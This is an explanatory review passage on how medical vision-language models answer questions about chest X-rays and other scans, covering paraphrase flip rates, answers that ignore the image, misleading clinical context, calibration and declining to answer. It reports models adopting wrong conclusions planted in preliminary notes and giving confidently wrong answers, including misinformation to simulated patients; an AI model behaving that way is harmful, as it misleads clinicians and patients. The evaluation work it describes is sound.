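For *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in the United States, PadChest in Spain and VinDr-CXR in Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question. GPT-5-mini then kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. This left 92,856 rewordings, about 3.5 per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged 500 of the question-rewording pairs and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 (91.6%).

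In one pair of questions about the same X-ray, MedGemma-4B answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and "no" to "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?" The two questions mean the same thing, so one of the answers must be wrong.

Other pairs are less clearly equivalent. MedGemma-4B also changed its answer between "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" "Collapsed lung" is a common name for a pneumothorax, but atelectasis is also a collapse of lung tissue, and another pair in the same list rewords "atelectasis" as "lung collapse". Some flips may therefore be reasonable responses to a change in meaning. The two AI judges disagreed on 8.4% of pairs, which is about as high as many of the flip rates below.

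SAIL Lab (2026), the University of New Haven group that created PSF-Med, last updated the dataset's leaderboard in August. On that page, the group mentions a clinician audit of 1,200 pairs and cites the dataset under a new title that calls it "clinician-audited", but does not give the audit's result.

Some types of rewording flipped answers much more often than others. Swapping in a synonym flipped the answer 6% to 8% of the time, and rearranging the grammar did so 10% to 15% of the time. Changing how the question framed the presence of a finding, such as asking "Is there any sign of cardiomegaly?" instead of "Is there cardiomegaly?", flipped the answer 25% to 35% of the time.

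### Flips per question and flips per rewording

Let $M(q)$ be a model's answer to the original question $q$, and let $P(q)$ be the set of its rewordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan define a flip as

$$\text{Flip}(M, q) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, p \in P(q) : M(p) \neq M(q)\right],$$

which equals 1 if at least one rewording changes the answer and 0 if none does. The average over all questions is the flip rate per question. The flip rate per rewording is the share of individual rewordings that change the answer. If one rewording out of four changes the answer, the whole question counts as flipped, but only a quarter of its rewordings do.

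The flip rate per question can be much higher than the flip rate per rewording. If each rewording changes the answer independently with probability $f$, the probability that at least one of $k$ rewordings changes it is $1-(1-f)^k$. On PadChest, MedGemma-4B flipped on 13.1% of rewordings. With about four rewordings per question, the formula predicts flips on about 43% of questions, and the preprint reports 42.4%. Its headline range of 3% to 37% is per rewording, while its rates per question range from 8% to 58%.

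The rate of changed answers per rewording is the chance that a second doctor who phrases the question differently gets a different answer, while the rate per question is closer to the chance that at least one of several colleagues gets a different answer.

SAIL Lab's August figures are per rewording and cover only the 12,791 questions with a yes-or-no answer:

| Model | MIMIC-CXR (%) | PadChest (%) | VinDr-CXR (%) |
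|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 6.4 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| CheXOne | 8.2 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 7.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 15.6 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| RadFM | 13.7 | 32.8 | 54.7 |

In the two cases with a rate of 0.8%, the model answered "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. SAIL Lab leaves these rates, which look like the best in the table, out of its averages.

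### Consistent answers that do not depend on the film

A model can give consistent answers to reworded questions because it makes little use of the image. On MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present, MedGemma-27B changed its answer on 9.4% of questions when they were reworded, and the smaller MedGemma-4B on 18.2%. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the film with a blank image, MedGemma-27B kept its answer 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for MedGemma-4B. When they used another patient's film, MedGemma-27B changed 19.6% of its answers and MedGemma-4B changed 30.8%.

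Even with blank images, MedGemma-27B changed its answer less often than MedGemma-4B when these questions were reworded, on about 15% of them compared with about 44%. Much of the larger model's consistency therefore seems to come from the text of the question.

MedGemma-27B was still slightly more accurate than MedGemma-4B on questions with verified labels (74.8% against 71.2%), so the answers it gives without the film may often be right. Its lead in consistency is uncertain. In the preprint's table of flips per rewording, it flips more than MedGemma-4B on two of the three datasets, and in the August figures it has a large advantage only on VinDr-CXR.

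*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tests five versions of medical models on two datasets and sorts each answer by whether it stays the same when the question is reworded and whether it changes when the film is removed. Models that changed their answers less often after rewording had a larger share of answers that were consistent but did not depend on the film (a correlation of −0.89 between the rate of changes and that share). Such answers were up to 99.6% accurate, and the models gave them with high confidence, so checking accuracy or confidence would not reveal the problem, but asking each question again without the film would.

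### Newer models on the hardest questions

In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested newer models on 500 questions from each dataset, chosen because other models had flipped their answers to them most often. The rates are again per rewording.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR (%) | PadChest (%) | VinDr-CXR (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
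| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.9 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 11.1 |

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 flipped on 5.7% to 9.7% of rewordings. These rates are not typical of the whole benchmark, and SAIL Lab warns against comparing them with the earlier table. The newer models probably flip less often on ordinary questions, but how much less is hard to guess because different models tend to flip on different questions. In the preprint, the average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07.

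The data file behind the leaderboard, also from SAIL Lab (2026), shows that the 500 VinDr-CXR questions repeat just 11 texts across different films, so trouble with one or two texts could raise a model's rate considerably. It also shows that Kimi K3 ran out of space while reasoning on about 10% of its MIMIC-CXR answers, which SAIL Lab dropped. If those were the harder cases, Kimi K3's rate is too low.

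Some flips occur even when the wording stays the same. When SAIL Lab asked GPT-5-mini the same questions about the same films a second time, the model changed 7.5% of its answers on MIMIC-CXR, 2.0% on PadChest and 3.0% on VinDr-CXR. Random variation could therefore account for more than half of its flips on each dataset. SAIL Lab did not repeat the questions for the other models, so the same may be true of them.

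The notes to the file also show that earlier scripts had set every reference answer to "yes", so the April preprint's accuracy figures for GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are unusable. The flip rates are unaffected because they depend only on whether a model's answers match one another.

The corrected accuracies again show that a model that answers more consistently does not necessarily make more use of the film. Of the three larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answers most often but gained the most from the film, scoring 87.6% on the PadChest questions with it and 62.6% without it. Claude Opus 5 with thinking off scored 72.0% with the film and 82.2% without it. On MIMIC-CXR, Opus 5 with adaptive thinking scored 62.8% with or without the film. Opus 5 may do better on other questions, since SAIL Lab selected these for being difficult.

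SAIL Lab also swapped films. On MIMIC-CXR, this led GPT-5.6 Sol to change 32% of its answers and Opus 5 to change 28% to 29%. Unlike the audit of open models in the previous section, SAIL Lab did not match the films by label, so a careful reader would also have kept many answers.

### A feature linked to flips in MedGemma-4B

Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked for what changes inside MedGemma-4B when it flips. They measured its leaning with the margin

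$$m = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model favours "yes". They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one they applied to layer 17 of MedGemma-4B's 34 layers has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active for each word or word fragment.

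Feature 3818 was among those that changed most across 158 clear flips. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes one case in detail. "Is there pleural effusion?" gave a margin of 8.75, a firm "yes", with the feature at 0, while "Is pleural fluid present?" gave a margin of −0.625, a weak "no", with the feature at 268.

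To test whether the feature helped cause the flip, they took the internal values $x$ for the reworded question and removed the change in the feature, $\Delta f$, along the direction $d$ in which it acts:

$$x' = x - \Delta f \, d.$$

The margin rose to 2.0 and the answer returned to "yes". Across all 158 flips, the same operation recovered 45% of the margin on average and reversed 23 flips (15%). The feature contributes to many flips, but most also have other causes.

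It is less clear what the feature represents. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan describe it as a response to formal phrasing that makes the model more cautious. In the other paper, they reject a simple split between formal and casual phrasing, because "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" is formal and leaves the feature at zero. They suggest instead that it separates questions about the presence of a finding from questions about ruling it out. The two papers also report conflicting measurements for questions of the form "Does this show…?", with the feature at 0 to 50 in one and at 296 in the other. Neither account explains why "Is there pleural effusion?", which asks about presence, left the feature at zero.

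### Suppressing the feature or retraining a few layers

The first remedy is to subtract Feature 3818's contribution every time the model answers. On MIMIC-CXR, this cut the share of questions with contradictory answers (flips) from 15.6% to 10.8%, a reduction of 31%, but lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. The model repeated slightly fewer of its answers than before when the image was blank, so the gain did not come from ignoring the film. On PadChest, flips fell by 20% and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

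This experiment used 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions, but the final benchmark has 3,266. The experiment probably predates the final check of the rewordings, so some of the flips it prevented may have been responses to rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

A simpler method, which needs no access to the model's internal values, uses software to convert every question to one standard sentence, such as "Is pneumothorax present in this chest radiograph?" This reduced the flip rate to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Combining it with the suppressed feature reduced the flip rate to 9.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. A model that runs without randomness gives identical answers to identical questions, so the remaining flips under the simpler method presumably come from wordings that the software failed to convert. Better software might remove most of them.

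The second remedy is fine-tuning, or further training, of layers 15 to 19. Sadanandan and Behzadan added a small set of adjustable values, about 0.1% of the model's size, and left the image encoder unchanged. When they trained the model only to give matching answers to matching questions, it learned to answer "yes" to everything. They therefore combined two penalties,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}},$$

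where the first grows when two wordings get different probabilities, the second grows when the answers are wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

On 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, or from about 23 flips to 7. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three answers that could easily be chance. On 250 PadChest questions, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The researchers had chosen these layers because Feature 3818 is in the middle of them, but training the earliest layers stabilised the margins even more, so finding the feature did not identify the best place to intervene.

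Fine-tuning may have a drawback that these accuracy figures don't measure. *Consistent but Dangerous* found that this kind of training greatly reduced flips but left most answers consistent but not dependent on the film.

### The order of images and answer options

The order of information in a prompt can also change the answer. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, tested this with brain MRI scans rather than chest X-rays. Each of the 90 patients had one of two kinds of tumour, and the models had to say which or answer "unsure". The ranges below cover two types of scan.

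| Model | Tumour names in reverse order: changed (%) | Scan slices in reverse order: changed (%) | Prompt rephrased: changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6–11 | 6–14 | 6–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7–11 | 11–21 | 3–11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14–17 | 8–17 | 6–9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 59–68 | 24–49 | 19–28 |

MedGemma-27B changed its diagnosis for most patients when the prompt listed the two tumours in the opposite order. Its accuracy was only 64% on one type of scan and 48% on the other, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which a small change to the prompt could alter.

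A single chest X-ray has no slices to reorder, and these rates do not apply to it directly. But the order of the answer options in multiple-choice tests such as ReXVQA could raise or lower the score of a model that is sensitive to order.

### Teaching ChatGPT before the test

Added context can also raise scores. In *The Effect of Structured Context on Chest Radiograph Interpretation*, Cusick, Guy and colleagues (2026) tested an unspecified version of ChatGPT on 50 chest X-rays with the prompt "Diagnose this X-ray image." It scored 28%. They then gave it a teaching module with 100 labelled films from Radiopaedia and instructions for reading a film systematically, and it scored 62% on the same 50 films.

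ChatGPT's detection rate rose from 20% to 80% for pneumothorax and from 0% to 100% for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It fell from 40% to 20% for atelectasis, and ChatGPT found no rib fractures either time. The 50 films covered ten diagnoses, so each percentage is based on about five films.

ChatGPT's score may have improved mainly because the module covered the same ten diagnoses as the test, in effect giving it a list of possible answers, rather than because it read the films better. Cusick and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the films could have affected the second score, that partial credit made the marking subjective, and that they changed two things at once. A fairer comparison would give the list of diagnoses in both rounds and use new films in the second.

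### Context that misleads

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, tested what happens when the added context is wrong. They built 240 cases from MIMIC-CXR, and ten models had to choose the main finding from twelve options:

1. The model sees only the current film.
2. It sees the film again with accurate context. This can be the reason for the examination, an earlier report, a preliminary note on the current film, an earlier film of the same patient, or an arrow pointing to the finding.
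3. It sees the film with misleading context. A radiologist has rewritten the text to suggest a different, plausible finding, while keeping details such as side and severity. The misleading images are another patient's earlier film or an arrow pointing to the wrong place.

The switch rate is the share of answers that were right in step 1 and became wrong once the context was added. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last column is the share of switches under misleading context that changed the answer to the suggested finding.

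| Context | Switch rate, accurate (%) | Switch rate, misleading (%) | Ended on the suggested finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Reason for the examination | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier film | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

Misleading text often led the models to answer with the finding it named, whereas misleading images made their answers less stable without shifting them in a particular direction. Lee and colleagues note that this difference may be partly because the images were weaker clues, as they did not check whether the images alone would suggest the intended finding.

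The high switch rates with accurate context suggest that many of the original answers were fragile. From the film alone, the models answered only 8% to 36% of cases correctly, and guessing among the twelve options would get about 8% right. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses, which any change to the prompt could alter. The effect of the misleading preliminary note is still hard to explain this way, because an accurate note caused so few switches.

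The benchmark also depends heavily on one radiologist, who chose the findings and wrote the misleading text. A second reader checked 51 cases and confirmed the true finding in 43, was unsure about six and questioned two.

### What history does for human readers

Ignoring the context would not be a good solution, because radiologists use it too. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which clinical history affected the accuracy of radiologists' reports and their confidence in them, and in which missing or wrong history could make the reports worse. But among the readers in *CheXthought*, history hurt almost as often as it helped.

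GPT-5.5 chose the right finding in 30.4% of cases from the film alone, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. A reader with such low accuracy on the film alone should usually defer to a colleague's note, unless there is reason to doubt it, but is no use for checking that note. A doctor who asked the model for a second opinion on a draft report would often get the draft's conclusion back, whether or not it was right. No radiologists took this test, so it is unknown how often the same notes would have misled them.

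Instructions can reduce the effect of misleading text. Lee and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 on the 73 cases it had originally answered correctly from the film. Telling it that the image was the main evidence made no clear difference. Telling it to prefer the image when the image and text disagreed lowered the switch rate from 76.7% to 41.1% for misleading notes and from 54.8% to 37.0% for misleading earlier reports. They did not test whether the same instruction also made GPT-5.5 disregard accurate notes, which would make those notes less useful.

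## Tests of confidence and of declining to answer

A model that is often wrong could still be useful if it gave a warning when an answer was unreliable. Researchers have looked for such a warning in the confidence a model states, the probabilities it computes for the possible answers, and the agreement among its answers to the same question asked many times. They have also tested whether models decline to answer when they should.

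### Stated confidence and the share correct

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two models each answer 300 questions, 100 at each of three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Well-calibrated model: right answers | Overconfident model: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| 80% | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 95% | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

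The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into groups by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

The well-calibrated model has an ECE of 0. The overconfident one has an ECE of (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.18.

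A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help identify its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of 0. AUC measures whether confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but not whether the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) points out that AUC would stay the same if a model halved every confidence it stated. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both properties.

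*OmniMed-Jev* reviews earlier work and reports that studies of medical multimodal models consistently find overconfidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a paper on brain MRI, cites audits in which average confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

### When an answer is worth giving

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and declining earns nothing. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect $p - k(1-p)$ points from answering, which is more than zero only if

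$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one ($k = 1$), the threshold is 50%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 90%. Most of the benchmarks described so far do not penalize wrong answers, so $k$ is 0 and a model should always guess.

A missed finding and a false alarm rarely do equal harm, so "no" and "yes" need separate confidence thresholds. Suppose the harm from a missed pneumothorax is 99 times the benefit of a correct "no", while the harm from a false alarm only equals the benefit of a correct "yes". The model should then answer "no" only if its confidence in that answer is above 99%, answer "yes" only if its confidence is above 50%, and refer the other films to a radiologist.

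In the earlier example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 films, 20 of which show a pneumothorax. Its "no" answers are right 99.8% of the time and its "yes" answers 15.5% of the time. If the model gives no other indication of confidence, its "no" answers meet their threshold and its "yes" answers don't. The radiologist would get the 116 films with "yes" answers, and the model would miss two pneumothoraces among the other 884.

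Handing a film to a radiologist also takes up the radiologist's time. If the scoring deducts $d$ points for this, the threshold for answering falls to $(k-d)/(1+k)$. A hospital with few radiologists would have reason to set a larger $d$ and accept less certain answers.

### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known test with an "I don't know" option is the second version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), developed by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. RadLE covers several kinds of scan and several parts of the body, so it is only indirect evidence about chest X-rays.

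The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) did not let models decline to answer. It contained 50 difficult cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays), each with a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The prompt asked for one specific diagnosis and forbade any statement of uncertainty. An exact answer scored one point, a partly correct answer half a point, and a wrong answer zero.

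Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. Among the models, GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. On the 13 X-rays, the radiologists scored 89% and GPT-5 31%, though with so few cases GPT-5's true rate could be from about 14% to 52%.

Those model scores were soon out of date. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases through Google's web interface. It scored between 52% and 60% in three runs through the API.

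The trainees' published scores are inconsistent, so Gemini 3 Pro may not have surpassed the trainees. In the original paper, they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would make their overall score about 56%, not the reported 45%. If the separate scores are right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees. Either way, it did far better than GPT-5 had three months earlier and far worse than the radiologists.

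RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, has 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes its results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models and radiologists rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4, or reply "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

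The radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (since superseded), scored 758. Each of the 200 cases was worth up to 10 points. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 69% right to score 758 and about 75% right to score 988.7. But a reader who got 100 cases right with full confidence and declined the other 100 would score 1,000, so the total doesn't show how many cases a reader attempted or got right.

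Gemini 3 Pro had the highest plain accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but it did not score the most points. Confident mistakes probably explain this, since The Decoder reports that several of the top commercial models made many of them. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a third measure, the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. The models with downloadable weights and the medically tuned models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

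The scoring rule is a big improvement on the first version's, but it is still lenient. Full-confidence answers have $k = 1$, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Deducting nine points for a wrong answer for every point given for a correct one would favour models that decline more often, and might change the ranking.

The rule may not reward honest use of the confidence scale either. If gains and losses match at every level, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $s(2p-1)$ on average at a level worth $s$ points. A model would then do best by claiming full confidence whenever $p$ is above 50%, whether it is 60% or 95%, and declining otherwise. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model gets its best expected result by stating its true probability.

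### Self-reported confidence and repeated answers

A chatbot's stated confidence is easy to obtain but may have little to do with its chance of being right. Another measure of confidence is how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times. In June 2026, Han, Shin and colleagues compared the two measures in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site, asked for a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and repeated every case 20 times. All the cases included ultrasound images, and only eight included an X-ray.

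Suppose a model picks option A 12 times, with an average confidence of 80%, and option B 8 times, with an average confidence of 90%. The study's measures would treat these 20 answers as follows:

- Mean self-reported confidence is the average for the most common answer, here 80%.
- The majority share is how often that answer appeared, here 60%.
- Relative entropy measures how scattered the answers are across the five options. It is $1 - H/\log_2 5$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ and $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose option $i$. It equals 1 if all 20 answers agree and 0 if they spread evenly over the options. Here it is 0.58.
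- The "Top Weighted Score" multiplies each option's share by its average confidence and takes the highest result. Option A gets 0.60 × 80 = 48 and option B gets 0.40 × 90 = 36, so the score is 48.

Only the Top Weighted Score had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy in all four models. The correlation was moderate for Gemini 3 Pro (0.52) and GPT-5 (0.43), and weak for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.30) and GPT-4o (0.22). For Gemini 3 Pro, the score's AUC was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen case the model got right had about an 83% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen case it got wrong.

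The Top Weighted Score also had the lowest ECE for GPT-5 (0.098) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.192). Part of the reason may be that the score multiplies the stated confidence by a share that can't exceed 1. The result is never higher than the stated confidence, which helps if a model is overconfident. The better ranking of right and wrong answers is stronger evidence that agreement adds information.

Another study can give a misleading picture of how overconfident models are. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer simulated patients' questions about 200 written radiology reports and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. The models saw no images. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 8 or more in 93.8% of its answers that contained clinically significant misinformation, Grok 4 in 100% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 61.5%.

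Those percentages show that confidence ratings would have been a poor way to filter out dangerous answers. A patient who ignored every answer from GPT-4o mini rated below 8 would still have received nearly all of its dangerous ones. The percentages do not by themselves show poor calibration. If a model rated its confidence in every answer at 9 out of 10 and was right 90% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, yet all of its errors would come with high confidence. Measuring calibration requires the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong.

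### Confidence on chest X-rays

The most recent calibration results for chest X-rays come from Erickson and Salehi's November 2026 study of tubes and lines (11 questions on each of 500 films). They measured confidence by the probability each model computed for the answer it chose, rather than by asking the model to state its confidence.

| Model | ECE | All answers right (%) | Most confident half right (%) |
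|---|---|---|---|
| Clef 27B | 0.025 | 87.1 | 97.0 |
| d1 3B | 0.171 | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.255 | 45.5 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.281 | 69.8 | 84.5 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.360 | 53.4 | 51.6 |

For d1 and MedGemma, the most confident half of the answers was slightly less accurate than the whole set, so a doctor who trusted only those answers would have gained nothing. Qwen3.8-27B's most confident answers were right only half the time. Gemma 4 was overconfident, but its confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

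Clef's ECE was a tenth of Qwen's, and it was 97% accurate on the half of its answers in which it was most confident. But it almost always answered "no", which was the right answer to about 87% of the questions. A program that always answered "no" with 87% confidence, without using the films, would have had an ECE near zero, so Clef's low ECE alone doesn't show that it solved the problem.

The 97% is less impressive for the same reason. Five of the 11 questions had fewer than 20 positive films out of 500, and Clef never answered "yes" to any of them. Those five questions account for 45% of all the answers, and "no" is right more than 96% of the time on them. The half of its answers that Clef was most confident in may therefore be mostly "no" answers about rare findings. Clef ranked the films better than the other models did, so its probabilities contain some information from the images, but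 neither its ECE nor its accuracy is evidence of this.

Calibration varies greatly with the task. When Erickson and Salehi gave Qwen3.8-27B the written reports of chest X-rays from PadChest and asked which findings the reports described, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, and 99% of the half of its answers it was most confident in were correct. These questions differed from those asked about the films, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a model that is well calibrated on text may not be well calibrated on films.

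In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on the marked region of the film than for correct answers that did not, so high confidence also does not show that an answer came from the right part of the film.

### Repeated sampling and its cost

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes a method that asks a model the same question several times, groups its answers by meaning and rejects the question if the answers are too scattered. The test used 706 questions about medical images, including 60 diagnostic cases with X-rays.

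With the stricter of two limits, GPT-4o answered 334 of the 706 questions and got 76.3% of them right. GPT-4.1 answered 499 and got 63.8% right. Per 100 questions, that works out as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 11 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45 | 26 | 29 |

GPT-4o made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-4.1, but it left more than half of the questions unanswered. Although both models are now old, the trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions is general. On average, using GPT-4o's answers would do more good than harm only if a mistake did less than about 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer did good. For GPT-4.1, the limit is about 1.8. If a mistake did nine times as much harm, a hospital would do better to use neither model's answers.

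A filter based on agreement can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. It would have passed Gemini 2.0's answers for all 41 of the large pneumothoraces that the model got wrong three times in the Ankara study.

Generating 20 answers to a question also takes about 20 times as much processing as generating one, and Han and colleagues found that the reasoning models were already much slower than GPT-4o. Taking the majority of ten answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 49% to 55%, but the other three models did not improve significantly.

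### Recalibration with local films

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence without leaving any extra questions unanswered. The usual method is temperature scaling, which *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applies to chest X-ray classifiers, separately for each finding. If $z$ is the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present, the corrected probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}.$$

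Researchers choose the temperature $T$ using X-rays with known answers. A value above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. With $T = 2$, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes about 81%. But dividing by $T$ never moves a probability across 50%, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" to most questions will still do so, with less confidence.

Correcting for how common a finding is can change a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a film a 90% chance of showing a pneumothorax, and this probability is accurate on a test in which half of the films show one. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 15.5% in a hospital where 2% of films show one. This assumes that films with and without the finding look the same in both places. They may not, because machines, patients and the share of AP films differ between hospitals. *OmniMed-Jev* also cites evidence that calibration gets worse when the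 data change.

For this reason, Erickson and Salehi conclude that models like those they tested need calibration on local data before hospitals can use their probabilities for decisions. They suggest that a short calibration step might recover much of Clef's advantage over Qwen3.8-27B, but they did not test this.

This approach requires many labelled films, but it does not require the model to leave questions unanswered. Only eight of the 500 films showed a Swan-Ganz catheter, far too few to set a reliable threshold for that question. A hospital that wanted 50 examples of a finding present in 2% of patients would need about 2,500 labelled films, and would probably have to repeat the work when it changed the model.

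### Getting models to decline and handing cases to a radiologist

Simply allowing a model to decline has modest effects. Khoramfar and colleagues removed slices from brain MRI scans until too little evidence remained for a diagnosis. Explicit guidance about when to answer "unsure" raised the rate of that answer from 73% to 80% on one type of scan and from 90% to 98% on the other. The rate barely changed on complete scans, so the guidance did not make the models decline indiscriminately.

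Some models rarely decline to answer even when they have no mammogram to examine. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models could choose "none of the above" when the mammogram was missing, blank or replaced by an unrelated photograph. On questions about the standard cancer-risk category, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma almost never did.

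Training may work better. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a way to train models to state better-calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions about medical images. When models had to withhold any answer below a set confidence, the trained models gave fewer wrong answers than the comparison models, which answered almost regardless of how hard the questions were. The gain came from withholding answers, so someone else would have to handle those cases.

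In a hospital, a radiologist would usually answer the questions a model declines. Erickson and Salehi's study gives a rough idea of the tradeoff between the model's errors and radiologists' workload. If Gemma 4 gave only the half of its answers in which it was most confident, its error rate would fall from 30% to 15.5%, but radiologists would have to answer the other 2,750 of the 5,500 questions. For Qwen3.8-27B, the same added workload would reduce the error rate only from 54.5% to 50.1%.

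Radiologists would save less time than those numbers suggest, because the 11 questions about one film would often be split between the model and the radiologist, who would then have to open the film anyway. A radiologist can skip a film only if the model is confident enough about every question that matters on it. Checking the model's confident answers would take more time, and the model's confidence might affect the radiologist's judgement. In a chest-imaging study covered by AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, high model confidence was associated with correct decisions by readers, but persuasive explanations could also lead them to accept wrong suggestions.

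## Experiments with doctors who see a model's answer

A doctor who sees a model's answer may correct it or be misled by it. Most studies of AI in radiology can't show which happens more often, because they test the software without radiologists, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). A doctor and a model can do better together than either does alone, but only if the doctor accepts the model's right answers more readily than its wrong ones.

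### Suggestions from conventional software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the clearest measurement of this bias, an experiment in mammography. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

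| Experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion (%) | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

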